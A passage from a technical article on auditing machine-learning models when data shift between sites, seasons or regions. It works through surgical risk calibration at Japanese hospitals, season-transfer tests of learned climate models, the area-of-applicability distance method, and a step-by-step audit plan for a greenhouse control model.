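Any count of how often concept shift dominates also depends on the method and on which inputs are recorded. In the invented hospital, the changed relation between inputs and outcome accounts for 78% of the loss if it switches last, 67% by the Shapley formula and 56% if it switches first. If a hospital starts to record a genetic alteration that was previously missing, some of the apparent change in the relation is reclassified as a shift in the inputs, although the patients are the same. The evidence is a good reason for auditors of tabular models to insist on some outcome data, but it doesn't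 show what happened at a particular hospital.

### Surgical complications at three Japanese hospitals

All these methods divide up whatever measure of performance the auditor chooses, so a poor choice can hide the problem. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (Nishino, Mase and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much this matters. The study analysed 35,702 stays at three hospitals of Nippon Medical School between January 2021 and March 2025. Its models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, need another operation, prolonged ventilation or new dialysis, or get an infection within 30 days of planned surgery. At least one of these outcomes occurred in 10.9% of stays.

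The researchers held out each hospital in turn, trained the models on the other two, and combined the predictions for all three. They compared models that used only information from before surgery with models that also used seven measurements from surgery and the six hours after it, such as the length of the operation and the patient's fluid balance.

The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. Calibration is whether its probabilities are right, so that complications occur in about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk. If q is the predicted probability and p the actual one, auditors often summarise calibration by fitting

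$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The ideal intercept a is 0 and the ideal slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.

| Model and inputs | AUC | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, before surgery | 0.784 | 0.921 | −0.144 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 0.810 | 0.899 | −0.222 |
| XGBoost, before surgery | 0.791 | 0.885 | −0.237 |
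| XGBoost, all inputs | 0.817 | 0.875 | −0.301 |
| LightGBM, before surgery | 0.788 | 0.913 | −0.287 |
| LightGBM, all inputs | 0.813 | 0.902 | −0.367 |

(LightGBM is another method that combines many decision trees.)

The models ranked patients about as well at held-out hospitals as on a random split. With all inputs, the AUC was 0.810 to 0.817 on held-out hospitals, compared with 0.808 to 0.825 on the random split. The predicted probabilities were less reliable. If the calibration slope and intercept come from the same fit, as the figures suggest, a predicted risk of 30% from LightGBM with all inputs corresponded to an actual risk of about 24%. The AUC cannot detect this kind of error because it depends only on how patients are ranked. For example, halving every patient's predicted odds would not change it.

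Adding the measurements from surgery improved the ranking in all three models but made the calibration slope and intercept slightly worse. One possible reason is that these measurements partly reflect how each hospital works. The hospitals differed most in median fluid balance, which was 1,050 ml at the largest hospital and 785 ml at the second largest. The Brier score still improved, from 0.082–0.083 to 0.078–0.080, because it depends on both ranking and calibration. An auditor who reported only that score would have missed the decline in calibration.

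Calibration also differed between the hospitals, which the combined figures don't show. At the smallest hospital, logistic regression with all inputs had a calibration slope of 1.238 and an intercept of 0.582. A predicted risk of 30% there corresponded to an actual risk of about 39%, compared with about 27% across all three hospitals. At the other two, the models generally had negative intercepts. Complication rates ranged only from 9.7% to 11.8%, so comparing them beforehand would have given little warning of these differences.

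Nishino and colleagues also tested models on a later period. Models trained on data from all three hospitals up to the end of 2023 had slopes between 1.000 and 1.048 and intercepts close to zero in 2024 and early 2025. A developer who ran only this test, which included no new hospital, would have concluded that the probabilities were ready to use. But the move between hospitals may not explain all of the miscalibration, because slopes on the random split were also below 1, at 0.887 to 0.954.

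The study's explanations could not have revealed the problem. The researchers computed SHAP values for each model's scores before a separate step converted those scores to probabilities. The explanations showed that long operations raised the predicted risk and that high albumin, a protein in the blood, lowered it. A model can have both patterns and still give every patient too high a probability.

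The researchers did not try to divide the calibration error among its causes, although they had the outcome data to do so. Decomposing the Brier score could show how much of any loss of accuracy came from a different mix of patients and how much from a changed relation between predictors and outcomes. The three hospitals belong to one academic network and share a payment system, so errors might be larger at a community hospital.

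A British score for the risk of death after surgery showed the same pattern in New Zealand. Libnanews reports that its AUC was 0.906 among 360,140 patients there, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Training on more hospitals may help. Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026), in *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, used 508,097 encounters from 14 institutions and found performance comparable with earlier models from a single centre, but factors specific to individual clinicians were among the most influential inputs. A hospital with different surgeons should find out how the model handles surgeons who were not in its training data.

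Whether poor calibration matters depends on how the hospital uses the model. If staff have time to recheck 20 patients each evening, they only need the model to rank patients correctly by risk. If they recheck everyone with a risk above 10%, or tell patients their risk before surgery, they need correct probabilities. The chest X-ray network that missed nearly all cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford also ranked patients well, but it used the old hospital's threshold.

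Calibration is also easier to repair than ranking, because the hospital may only need to estimate a new slope and intercept. It still needs local outcomes to do this. With a complication rate of 10.9%, 200 patients are enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 4 percentage points, and 1,000 patients to within about 2. The smallest of the three hospitals had about 117 eligible operations a month, so it would need eight or nine months to collect 1,000 outcomes.

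## Learned climate models trained in one season and tested in the others

Three hospitals or two summers are too few to show whether a larger shift usually means a larger loss of accuracy, but climate simulations supply enough data to test this. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained 336 models, each on one season in one region, and tested each model on that region's other three seasons.

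A learned climate model replaces a slow calculation inside a climate simulation. It takes the average state of the atmosphere over a large grid cell and predicts how clouds and other processes too small for the grid will change that state. These models are relevant here, although they are not decision systems, because the researchers trained them on each season and tested them on every other.

### How the tests worked

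The data come from ClimSim, a ten-year simulation of a climate with no long-term trend. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues blanked out the top 15 of its 60 atmospheric levels, which drifted from year to year, so that the drift would not distort the comparison of seasons. They chose seven network designs, five of them leading entries in a public competition. They trained each design separately on each season in each of four regions (the tropics and mid-latitudes of both hemispheres), with three random seeds. This produced 336 models, and testing each on the three seasons it had not been trained on gave 1,008 results.

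Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so a high error in July does not prove that a January model transferred badly. The researchers therefore divide the error by that of a model trained on the test season:

$$e_r(i,j) = \frac{\text{error in season } j \text{ of the model trained on season } i}{\text{error in season } j \text{ of the model trained on season } j}.$$

If a model trained in winter has an average error of 6 when tested in summer, and a model trained in summer has an average error of 4 when tested in the same season, the ratio of their errors is 1.5. The cattle posture study did not include this comparison.

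The ratio has its own drawback, because a model that is equally bad in every season scores a perfect 1. In a smaller experiment on radiation at the Earth's surface, a set of physical formulas with 38 adjustable numbers had the steadiest ratio. The ratio rose much more steeply for an ordinary network with 8.4 million adjustable numbers, but that network predicted better in every season. An auditor choosing between two models should look at their errors as well as their ratios.

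Stanley-Clamp and colleagues use seasons as a stand-in for climate change and checked whether this is reasonable. They took 200 designs of a simple network that predicts monthly rainfall from three inputs, using a reconstruction of weather since 1979. They trained each design on one season and tested it on the opposite one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of the four regions, designs with lower errors in the opposite season also had significantly lower errors in the later years. The correlation was unreliable where the later years were too similar to the earlier ones to separate good designs from bad.

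This is encouraging for a developer with only one year of data, who could hold out seasons within that year to choose between models. But the test only ranks the models and does not estimate how much accuracy the chosen one will lose next year. It may also work better for rainfall than for irrigation, because crops are at a different stage in September, and an irrigation model trained on July data could fail then but still work well the following July.

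### Energy distance

To measure how far apart two seasons are, the researchers used energy distance, which compares the gaps between two samples with the gaps inside each. If X and X′ are independent draws from one season's inputs and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the other's, it is

$$2\,E\|X-Y\| - E\|X-X'\| - E\|Y-Y'\|.$$

The four pairs that take one value from the sample {0, 2} and one from the sample {3, 5} differ by 3, 5, 1 and 3, an average of 3. Two random draws from {0, 2}, with replacement, are equal half the time and differ by 2 otherwise, so their average gap is 1. The same is true of {3, 5}. Doubling the average gap between the samples and subtracting the average gap within each gives 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. Statisticians often call this the squared distance and report its square root, 2, but Stanley-Clamp and colleagues use 4.

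The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it will also detect a change in how the inputs vary together. Like the domain classifier, it requires no outcome data.

Models usually lost more accuracy in seasons farther from their training season. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations between energy distance and the logarithm of the error ratio when the researchers grouped the results in four ways.

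| Results grouped by | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.45 (northern tropics) | 0.57 (northern mid-latitudes) |
| Predicted quantity | 0.32 (temperature, vapour and cloud) | 0.54 (rain, snow and wind) |
| Training season | 0.21 (September–November) | 0.48 (December–February) |
| Network design | 0.34 (U-Net) | 0.54 (encoder-decoder LSTM) |

The correlation was positive in all 18 groups, but distance accounted for only about 4% to 32% of the variation within a group (the squared correlation). An auditor who knew only the distance could say that a far season was riskier than a near one, but could not predict a particular model's loss with any precision.

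The evidence is also weaker than 1,008 independent results would be. Energy distance is the same in both directions, so four seasons give six distances in each region and 24 in total. The rest of the variation comes from repeating those 24 shifts with different models and predicted quantities. The published p-values are calculated as if the repeats were independent observations, which makes the relation look more certain than it is.

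These conditions favoured a measure based on inputs. The laws of physics are the same in January and July, so the researchers treat a change of season as covariate shift. This may not be exactly true, because the models receive only averages over large grid cells, and different clouds can produce the same average. A distance between inputs would probably predict losses less well on a farm or in a hospital, where the relation between inputs and outputs often changes.

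### Two kinds of exception

Models trained on northern winter or summer predicted radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was farther from both training seasons in energy distance. For the winter models, the advantage came mainly from predicting the heat radiation reaching the ground, which depends mostly on temperature and humidity. Spring resembles winter in both because the cold, dry air persists, while autumn still holds some of summer's warmth and moisture. For the summer models, the advantage came mainly from predicting absorbed sunlight, because incoming sunlight is closer to summer levels in spring than in autumn. The energy distance also counted hundreds of other inputs that hardly mattered for these predictions.

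The other exceptions are ratios below 1, where a model did better than one trained on the test season itself. This happened mainly with changes in cloud water and ice in the lower atmosphere. Autumn values cover nearly the whole summer range and extend beyond it, so the autumn training data included almost the full range of summer values. Training on a narrow range and testing on a wider one is likely to be harder, but a symmetric distance is the same in both directions and can't reflect this difference.

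*Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility* (2026) also found that direction matters, using models that predict how many people travel between places. The models transferred less well when the distributions of their inputs differed more. But they transferred better when neighbouring areas resembled each other more strongly in the new place than in the old one, a change that an auditor would misread if they assumed every difference made transfer worse.

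### The area of applicability

Energy distance gives one number for a whole season, but an auditor may need to know which fields or patients the model can handle. For maps, Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, designed a measure that calculates a distance for each new point. The model's "area of applicability" is their term for the region where its cross-validated error should hold on average. The auditor finds this area as follows:

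1. Standardise every input, using the mean and standard deviation of the training data.
2. Multiply each input by its importance to the model, such as the rise in error when someone shuffles that input.
3. For each new point, find the distance to the nearest training point.
4. Divide this by the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Calculate the same index for every training point, using its nearest neighbour from a different cross-validation fold.
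6. Take the largest of these training values as the threshold, after discarding outliers (values above the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range).
7. Exclude every new point whose index is above the threshold.

With w for importance and x for the standardised inputs, the index of a new point k is

$$DI_k = \frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_{kj}-x_{ij})^2},$$

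where i runs over the training points and d̄ is the average distance between them. An index of 0 means that some training point has identical values for every input with a nonzero weight. An index above 1 means that the nearest training point is farther away than two training points typically are from each other.

*Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies this method to a forest model in the Carpathian Mountains, using importance weights from XGBoost.

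Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. Errors inside the area were on average similar to the cross-validated error, while errors outside it were considerably larger. In one example with 50 training points, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

The threshold depends on how the auditor divides the data into folds. In a second example, the training points lay in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, most points had a close neighbour in another fold, so the threshold was strict and the method excluded most of Europe. When whole clusters were held out, much as in spatial block testing, the method included a far larger area. The cross-validated error rose from 0.019 to 0.036, still somewhat below the true error of 0.046 inside that area.

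The exclusion step is still needed even with better folds. According to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), even spatial cross-validation overestimated accuracy when a map extended well beyond the training conditions. The estimate was closer to the map's true accuracy when the map covered only the area of applicability.

### What the importance weights leave out

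Weighting each variable by its importance might remove the climate study's first kind of exception, because temperature and humidity would count for more when the model predicts heat radiation. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did not test this. In Meyer and Pebesma's example, weighting raised the correlation between the index and the true error from 0.62 to 0.71.

But the weights are themselves an explanation of the model, so the distance has the same limitation as attributions. It gives little or no weight to an input that the model ignored, even if that input determines the outcome in the new region.

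Suppose the irrigation model also receives soil salinity. Every training field had too little salt to matter, so the model gives salinity a weight of zero. In the new region (also invented), salinity is five standard deviations higher, and growers must add water to flush salt from the roots. A new field there has the same temperature as its nearest training field but differs by 0.1 standard deviations in dryness and 5 in salinity. If the three inputs are independent and normally distributed, the field's unweighted index is 2.2, a clear warning.

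Suppose the auditor now weights each input by how much shuffling it raises the mean squared error. For this model, the rise is twice the square of the input's weight in the model, which gives 0.72 for dryness, 0.32 for temperature and zero for salinity. The dissimilarity index falls to 0.08. The thresholds in Meyer and Pebesma's two examples were 0.64 and 0.50, so a similar threshold would place the field well inside the area of applicability, even though the model's decisions will leave it short of water. The relation between salt and water need has not changed here, so this is a covariate shift. It is visible in data the auditor already has, but the weighting hides it by giving salinity a weight of zero.

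Dropping the weights would bring back false alarms about inputs that really are irrelevant. It seems better to compute the index both with and without weights, and to ask an agronomist about any input that makes a field look distant only in the unweighted version. Meyer and Pebesma also suggest that experts could set the weights before anyone trains the model, and an agronomist would probably give salinity some weight.

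A shortcut causes the opposite problem, because it gets too much weight. If the wolf classifier's distance measure depended almost entirely on snow, a husky in snow would be very close to the training wolves. It would fall inside the area, and the classifier would call it a wolf.

Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, acknowledge that their extension of the method inherits such problems. They count the training points within the threshold instead of measuring the distance to the nearest one. They argue that a high count matters even more when a model relies on spurious inputs, because it reduces the risk of poor extrapolation. A high count would not help with the husky, since the nearby training points would all be wolves in snow.

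The weights also make it harder to compare models. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) considers the count less suitable for a validation method that should work for any model, because the same training data can give different counts with different models. Neither version can include a factor that nobody recorded. Meyer and Pebesma say that a factor missing from the model is also missing from its area, so they regard the area as a precondition for reliable predictions and not a guarantee.

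### How well distance predicts error

Schumacher and colleagues tested both measures on simulated maps of Europe. They used cross-validation to fit a curve from each measure to the expected error, then compared the expected errors with the true ones. The dissimilarity index reached an R² of 0.57 when the training points were scattered at random and 0.40 when they were clustered. The count of nearby points reached 0.74 and 0.71, respectively. With clustered points, the index underestimated the error at the more distant locations, which would worry an auditor most.

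These figures are based on average errors over groups of places with similar scores. When Meyer and Pebesma tried to predict the error at individual places inside the area, their R² averaged only 0.21. Results should be weaker on real data, because both studies generated the outcome entirely from climate variables that the model received, and no hidden factor could change how the outcome depended on them.

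Distance from the training data can predict a model's average performance on a whole data set very well. *CaliPPer* (2026) uses it this way for models that predict whether molecules bind to each other. It uses labelled data to fit how performance declines with distance, then estimates performance on new, unlabelled sets. In one cross-validation with 75 test sets, its estimates were off by 0.008 on average, and in a harder setting by 0.070. A developer with many past seasons could fit a similar curve, but two or three seasons would not be enough to estimate its slope.

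*MIST* (2025) measures the distance between data sets using the numbers a network uses to represent them. The network estimates how strongly two variables depend on each other, and its error grew with a data set's distance from the training data. The paper calls this distance an effective proxy for the loss of performance. But it has the same weakness as importance weights, because two data sets that the network represents identically have a distance of zero, however much they differ.

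A test on real ports gave weaker results. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimates trade from satellite images with a model trained on American ports, and calculates the dissimilarity index for each port. Across 60 random splits of the American ports into halves, the rank correlation between the index and the held-out error averaged 0.25. It was positive in 56 splits, but the splits reuse the same ports, so they are not independent tests.

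The paper then applies the model to 35 Russian ports and argues that the relation "licenses a per-port statement of expected accuracy" where no trade statistics exist. This seems too strong for a correlation of 0.25, especially since the model's estimate for the median American port was already off by a factor of 2.9. No Russian port was more dissimilar than the most dissimilar American one, but 33 fell in the farthest quarter of the American range. The American data also cannot show whether the same image corresponds to the same amount of trade in Russia. If it does not, the estimate could be badly wrong even for a port with a close American match.

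## A greenhouse controller taken through an audit before deployment

The climate study could test every model on three other seasons because its data came from a simulation. An auditor is more likely to have one model, one season of records and one accuracy figure. *Explainable AI for Smart Greenhouse Control* (Bashir, Henna and Furey, 2025) describes such a case. Its model uses readings from 28 sensors in a tomato greenhouse to choose among six groups of settings for 16 actuators, such as lamps, heating pipes, windows and screens. On data from one six-month crop, the model's choices matched the recorded ones 95% of the time.

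Bashir and colleagues present explanations of these choices as a reason for growers to trust the controller. They did not test it in another season or at another site. The crop records are public, so an auditor can plan in some detail how to check the controller before a grower lets it run a greenhouse.

### What the 95% measures

The data come from the second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition at Wageningen University & Research in Bleiswijk, the Netherlands. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes six identical 96 m² compartments, where cherry tomatoes grew from December 2019 to the end of May 2020. Five international teams each ran a compartment remotely with their own algorithms, and Dutch growers ran the sixth by hand. Bashir and colleagues do not say which compartments their data came from.

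A clustering algorithm sorted the 16 actuators into six groups, and the controller predicts only which group to activate. One group contains both the CO₂ supply and the windows on the sheltered side, so a grower instructed to activate it would not know whether to add CO₂ or let it escape.

The 95% accuracy figure counts a prediction as correct when it matches the recorded setting. The paper describes the task as minimising the energy that the actuators use, but it reports only how often the predictions match the recorded settings. Net profit ranged from €3.10 per m² in the growers' compartment to €6.86 in the best one, and a controller could copy the settings from either with 95% accuracy.

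Greenhouse settings may also change slowly compared with five-minute records. If a setting lasts for L records on average, a rule that always repeats the previous setting is wrong only on the first of them, so its accuracy is

$$1-\frac{1}{L}.$$

The rule reaches 95% accuracy once settings last for 20 records, or 100 minutes. It would be useless as a controller because it never changes a setting. Bashir and colleagues do not report the rule's accuracy, so we can't tell how much better their model is.

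The controller could have learned something similar, because its inputs include the state of the equipment. One of the six groups contains only the blackout screen, and LIME showed that the screen's past positions were the main influence on predictions of its position. A controller that simply left the screen where it was would produce the same explanation, so this result does not confirm Bashir and colleagues' conclusion that the controller responds to the crop's need for darkness.

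The test data may also have been too similar to the training data. The controller receives a rolling window of recent readings, and the published procedure creates these windows before dividing them between training and testing. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their records. If the windows were divided at random, nearly every test window had a near-copy in the training data, as with the minutes of cattle posture. The paper does not report how they were divided.

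### Two rankings of the sensors

The controller is a temporal fusion transformer, a time-series network with a component that weights each sensor's reading at every time step before passing it to later layers. The weights ranked the blackout screen's position, the temperature of the grow pipe (a heating pipe at crop height) and the electrical conductivity of the drain water as the most influential inputs. SHAP ranked air temperature and total light first, with the grow pipe and humidity also influential. Bashir and colleagues write that the "convergence" of the two methods confirms that the attributions are robust.

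Only the grow pipe appears in both lists of named sensors. Two lists of three and four sensors picked at random from the 28 would share at least one sensor 38% of the time. The paper's charts show the top ten from each method, but two random lists of ten would share three or four sensors on average. An auditor should check whether the complete rankings agree more than random rankings would.

Both rankings can be right, because they measure different things. A large built-in weight means the network passes on a lot of a sensor's signal, but later layers may use little of it. SHAP measures the effect on the output, and it may divide the credit between sensors whose readings change together, such as the screen's position and the light.

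Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that a claim of stability is meaningless unless it names the attribution method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's heat maps before and after the final stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so that corrected mistakes would not affect the comparison. For each image, they divided the area that both maps highlighted by the total area that either map highlighted. A score of 1 means the highlighted area stayed the same.

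| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3, DenseNet201 and ResNet50V2 all had an AUC above 0.99, but the most stable network is InceptionV3 under one method and DenseNet201 under the other. ResNet50V2 comes last under both, so a caption in the paper overstates the difference by calling it a complete reversal. The two methods are similar in that both use gradients inside the network, so less similar methods might disagree more.

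X-ray heat maps can't show how much a greenhouse controller's explanations depend on the method used. But Elangovan and Ting's objection to drawing a general conclusion from one method applies to any model, even though they don't require different methods to agree. It counts against the claim of convergence because Bashir and colleagues draw a general conclusion from two methods that rank different sensors first.

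Perfect agreement among attribution methods would not have shown that the controller transfers, either. All five methods highlighted the watermark on the cat and dog pictures, even when there was no reason for the network to use it.

### The order of the audit

The audit starts with steps that need only the records, so that a bad controller can fail before anyone risks a crop.

1. Name the new settings and work out what errors would cost there.
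2. List suspected shortcuts before looking at any explanation.
3. Hold out whole compartments and whole blocks of weeks.
4. Compare two attribution methods in each held-out block.
5. Remove the context inputs, which tell the model where it is, what time of year it is or what the equipment is already doing, and retest.
6. Measure the distance between the training data and each new setting.
7. Run the controller in the new setting without giving it control of the actuators.
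8. Repeat the audit after retraining.

The auditors write the list of shortcuts before looking at the explanations because almost any greenhouse sensor looks sensible once a chart ranks it first. In the blinded study of dog-breed classifiers, people who had no particular cue in mind did not clearly reject the faulty models.

### Costs and suspected shortcuts

Suppose a grower near Bleiswijk wants to use the controller next winter, and a company in southern Spain is also interested. The auditor may approve the controller for one of these new settings and reject it for the other. Both bring different weather and prices, but the Spanish site also has much more winter light and probably different equipment.

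A controller that decides every five minutes and is right 95% of the time makes about 14 wrong choices a day, and some lose much more money than others. Hemming and colleagues simulated the greenhouse and its crop and found that net profit responded much more strongly to lighting than to temperature or CO₂. Two extra hours of lamp light a day for one week added about €0.10 per m² to profit around the tenth week after planting. The same change reduced profit towards the end of the crop, when there was more sun and tomatoes sold for less. The auditor should therefore convert errors into money and set a limit in advance, such as a loss of €0.50 per m² (an invented figure).

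The organisers also gave the teams fixed prices before the competition began. Electricity cost €0.08 per kWh during the day and €0.04 at night. The sensors do not measure prices, so if the price of electricity doubles, the controller will receive the same readings and run the lamps for just as long. The attributions would not change either, even though this would be concept shift.

The organisers' account suggests several shortcuts that the controller may have learned:

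- **The state of the equipment.** The controller may repeat whatever the screens and lamps are already doing.
- **The end of the competition.** Two teams raised the temperature sharply in the last weeks, probably to ripen the remaining fruit before the final harvest on 29 May. The controller may have learned to heat the greenhouse in bright spring weather, which would be a mistake if the crop were to continue into summer.
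- **The team.** Conductivity, which ranked third in the built-in weights, peaked in one compartment in the middle of the season. It could identify that compartment and the habits of the team that ran it.
- **The night tariff.** If the teams ran their lamps when electricity was cheap, the controller may have learned the Dutch tariff from the darkness outside.

The auditor can test the first suspicion immediately by changing only the recorded position of the screen and counting how many predictions change. This applies the spurious score from the X-ray study to a sensor.

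### Holding out compartments and weeks

*Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, Second Edition (2019)* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) contains public data from all six compartments, including both the settings the teams requested and those the equipment achieved. The teams were in control for 23 weeks, which gives about 46,000 five-minute records per compartment.

The auditor should hold out a compartment and a block of weeks together. Holding out only the compartment would leave training data from the other five, which had the same weather at the same minute, and holding out only the weeks would leave the same team's decisions from before and after them. With four blocks of about six weeks, the auditor would train the model on five compartments outside one block, test it on the sixth inside that block, and repeat this for all 24 combinations. Dropping a few days of training data on either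 side of each block would prevent overlap at the edges.

The results will be hard to interpret because each team had its own strategy. One team might open the windows when another would not, even with identical readings. A low score in a held-out compartment may therefore mean only that its team disagreed with the other five.

It would help to decide first whose decisions the controller should copy. The auditor could train it only on the most profitable compartment, test it on held-out weeks there, and use the organisers' simulation to estimate whether its choices would have made money in the other compartments. Even the best team's decisions were not ideal to copy, because in the simulation, using its lamps at different times would have added €1.40 per m² to its profit.

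The data do not include another tomato season. *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, First Edition (2018)* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) provides records from the same site from August to December 2018, but for cucumbers. The *4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* data set covers two months of dwarf tomatoes in 2024. If the controller failed on either, the auditor could not tell whether the season or the crop caused the failure.

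### What a few good seasons can show

All 24 tests together cover one season at one site. Suppose that more seasons become available and the controller passes in every one. If it fails in a share p of all seasons, and the seasons are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)ᵏ of passing k in a row. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

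| Seasons without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

After three good seasons, the auditor still cannot rule out that the controller fails more often than it works. The 63% bound is the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, not the chance of failure next year, and the true rate may be far lower. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure in the fourth season would be 20%.

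One failure in ten seasons raises the bound from 26% to 39%. The auditor must define failure before seeing the results, for example as exceeding the limit of €0.50 per m². Otherwise, the auditor could reclassify a bad season as acceptable afterwards.

The calculation is also optimistic because it treats seasons as independent and assumes that future seasons will resemble past ones. Consecutive seasons may share equipment, staff and prices, so ten of them can contain less information than ten independent ones. Ten good winters in Bleiswijk are little evidence of how the controller would perform in Spain.

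No grower will wait 59 years, so the auditor also needs other evidence. Knowing why a controller should work, and which conditions would make it fail, can justify more confidence than the count alone. Explanations may help if the auditor checks them against the scores.

### Attributions, context inputs and distance

In each held-out block, the auditor can compute SHAP values and measure how much the predictions change when they shuffle one sensor at a time. Because each sensor contributes a window of readings, and neighbouring readings are nearly identical, the auditor should add up each sensor's SHAP values over the window before comparing sensors, and shuffle whole windows instead of single readings.

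The auditor then compares the two complete rankings, block by block. Some disagreement is normal, so it helps to retrain the controller from a different random starting point and see how much a single method's ranking changes. If both methods rank the screen's position highly in the blocks with the worst scores, that position is the first input to remove. If they disagree, the auditor should try removing the top sensors from each list.

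Next, as with the cattle model's sensors, the auditor retrains the controller without some of its inputs, starting with screen position, lamp state and drain conductivity. Accuracy on neighbouring records will probably fall. If accuracy in held-out compartments and weeks stays the same or improves, the controller should run without those inputs.

However, a good controller may have a legitimate reason to use the screen's current position, because without that reading it might open and close the screen every few minutes. The auditor should count how often each version changes its choice, and separately score the records where the setting actually changed. If settings last 100 minutes on average, those records are 5% of the total, so a controller could get every one of them wrong and still be 95% accurate.

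Calculating the distance to a new setting requires only sensor readings, which the Spanish company could supply from last winter. The auditor can calculate the dissimilarity index with and without importance weights, as with soil salinity in the irrigation example. Readings from the 2018 and 2024 competitions show the distance between seasons at Bleiswijk. If Spain is much farther away than either, the controller probably needs Spanish training data. A short distance is less informative because it doesn't include electricity prices or the grower's planned date for clearing the crop.

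### Running the controller without the actuators

The next step is to install the controller in the new greenhouse and let it recommend settings while the grower, or the existing system, stays in charge. Every few days, an agronomist reviews the recommendations that differed most from the settings actually used. This will reveal practical faults, such as a sensor that reports in different units, and it requires little besides staff time.

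But the controller's mistakes never affect the readings it receives next. Suppose it recommends leaving the windows open on a cold night. The grower closes them, and five minutes later the controller receives readings from a warm greenhouse. If the controller had been operating the windows, the next readings would have come from a cold greenhouse, perhaps colder than any in its training data, and its next choice might have been worse. The 95% accuracy on recorded data has the same limitation.

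A simulation can include this feedback. The simulation Hemming and colleagues used matched the real harvest for most of the season but missed a rise in production in the last two weeks. After the simulation, the controller needs a trial with real plants. *IGrow* (2021) reports two pilot projects in which computers received readings from real greenhouses and sent commands to their actuators. Even if both pilots succeeded and counted as independent seasons, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 78%.

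O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that such local tests are the only reliable ones. A test set can never contain all the variation a model will encounter, so the model's error rate on the test set may not resemble its error rate in use. They cite a network that was about 97% accurate on camera-trap photographs like those it was trained on, but as little as 36% accurate on other data sets from the same region. In a University of Exeter press release about the paper, the researchers say the only reliable way to evaluate a model is to test it "within your specific use case."

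They want developers to put models online so that users can run them on their own labelled images, but they do not ask for live trials as such. They mention limits on scaling up such tools as a drawback. Testing on photographs is easy because the animal in the picture is the same whatever the model predicts. A controller is harder to test because its decisions change the greenhouse, so old records can't show how a crop would have grown under its control.

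A greenhouse trial takes about six months and adds one season to the count. A small trial can limit the money at risk. The most and least profitable compartments in the competition differed by €3.76 per m², or about €360 for one compartment but €37,600 for a hectare. A grower could therefore reasonably try the controller in one compartment first, with fixed limits on temperature and humidity and someone ready to take over.

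O'Shea-Wheller and Murray are right that passing a test elsewhere cannot replace a local test. But failing elsewhere is still informative, because a controller that fails on held-out weeks at Bleiswijk is not ready for a trial in Spain. A local trial also covers only the season in which it runs.

### After retraining

Growers will probably retrain the controller as new seasons arrive, and an auditor may want to reuse the old explanations. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, tested whether explanations of an old fraud detector still describe newer ones. The detectors were isolation forests, which split the data at random and flag transactions that take few splits to separate from the rest.

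For each transaction, Ozechi replaced the five inputs that the old explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the new detector's score changed. He then did the same with the top five inputs from the new detector's own explanation. Replacing the old explanation's inputs changed the score 72% to 77% as much as replacing the new explanation's inputs, and about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing five inputs chosen at random. The gap between the old and new explanations did not widen over the four later periods.

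So the old explanations were out of date but still informative, at least on this one data set. How surprising this is depends on how he retrained the detectors, which the preprint describes in two different ways. In one place, each new detector learns only from its own period. In another, it learns from all the data up to that point. In that case, even the last detector shares 60% of its training data with the old one, so we would expect their explanations to be similar.

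The study also does not cover concept shift, the change that would worry a grower most. Ozechi detected none in the data, and isolation forests could not have responded to it directly because they learn without fraud labels. A greenhouse controller retrained on a new team's decisions could change much more. Producing new explanations takes only computing time, so there is little reason not to do it.

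Comparing the old and new explanations can then show what the retraining changed. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old model's attributions from the new model's for the same case:

$$\Delta\phi_j(x) = \phi_j^{\text{new}}(x)-\phi_j^{\text{old}}(x).$$

If retraining lowers the irrigation model's weight for dryness from 0.6 to 0.1 and leaves its weight for temperature unchanged, the new model differs from the old one by −0.5 times dryness. The auditor must use the same cases and reference averages for both models, or a change in the weather will look like a change in the model.

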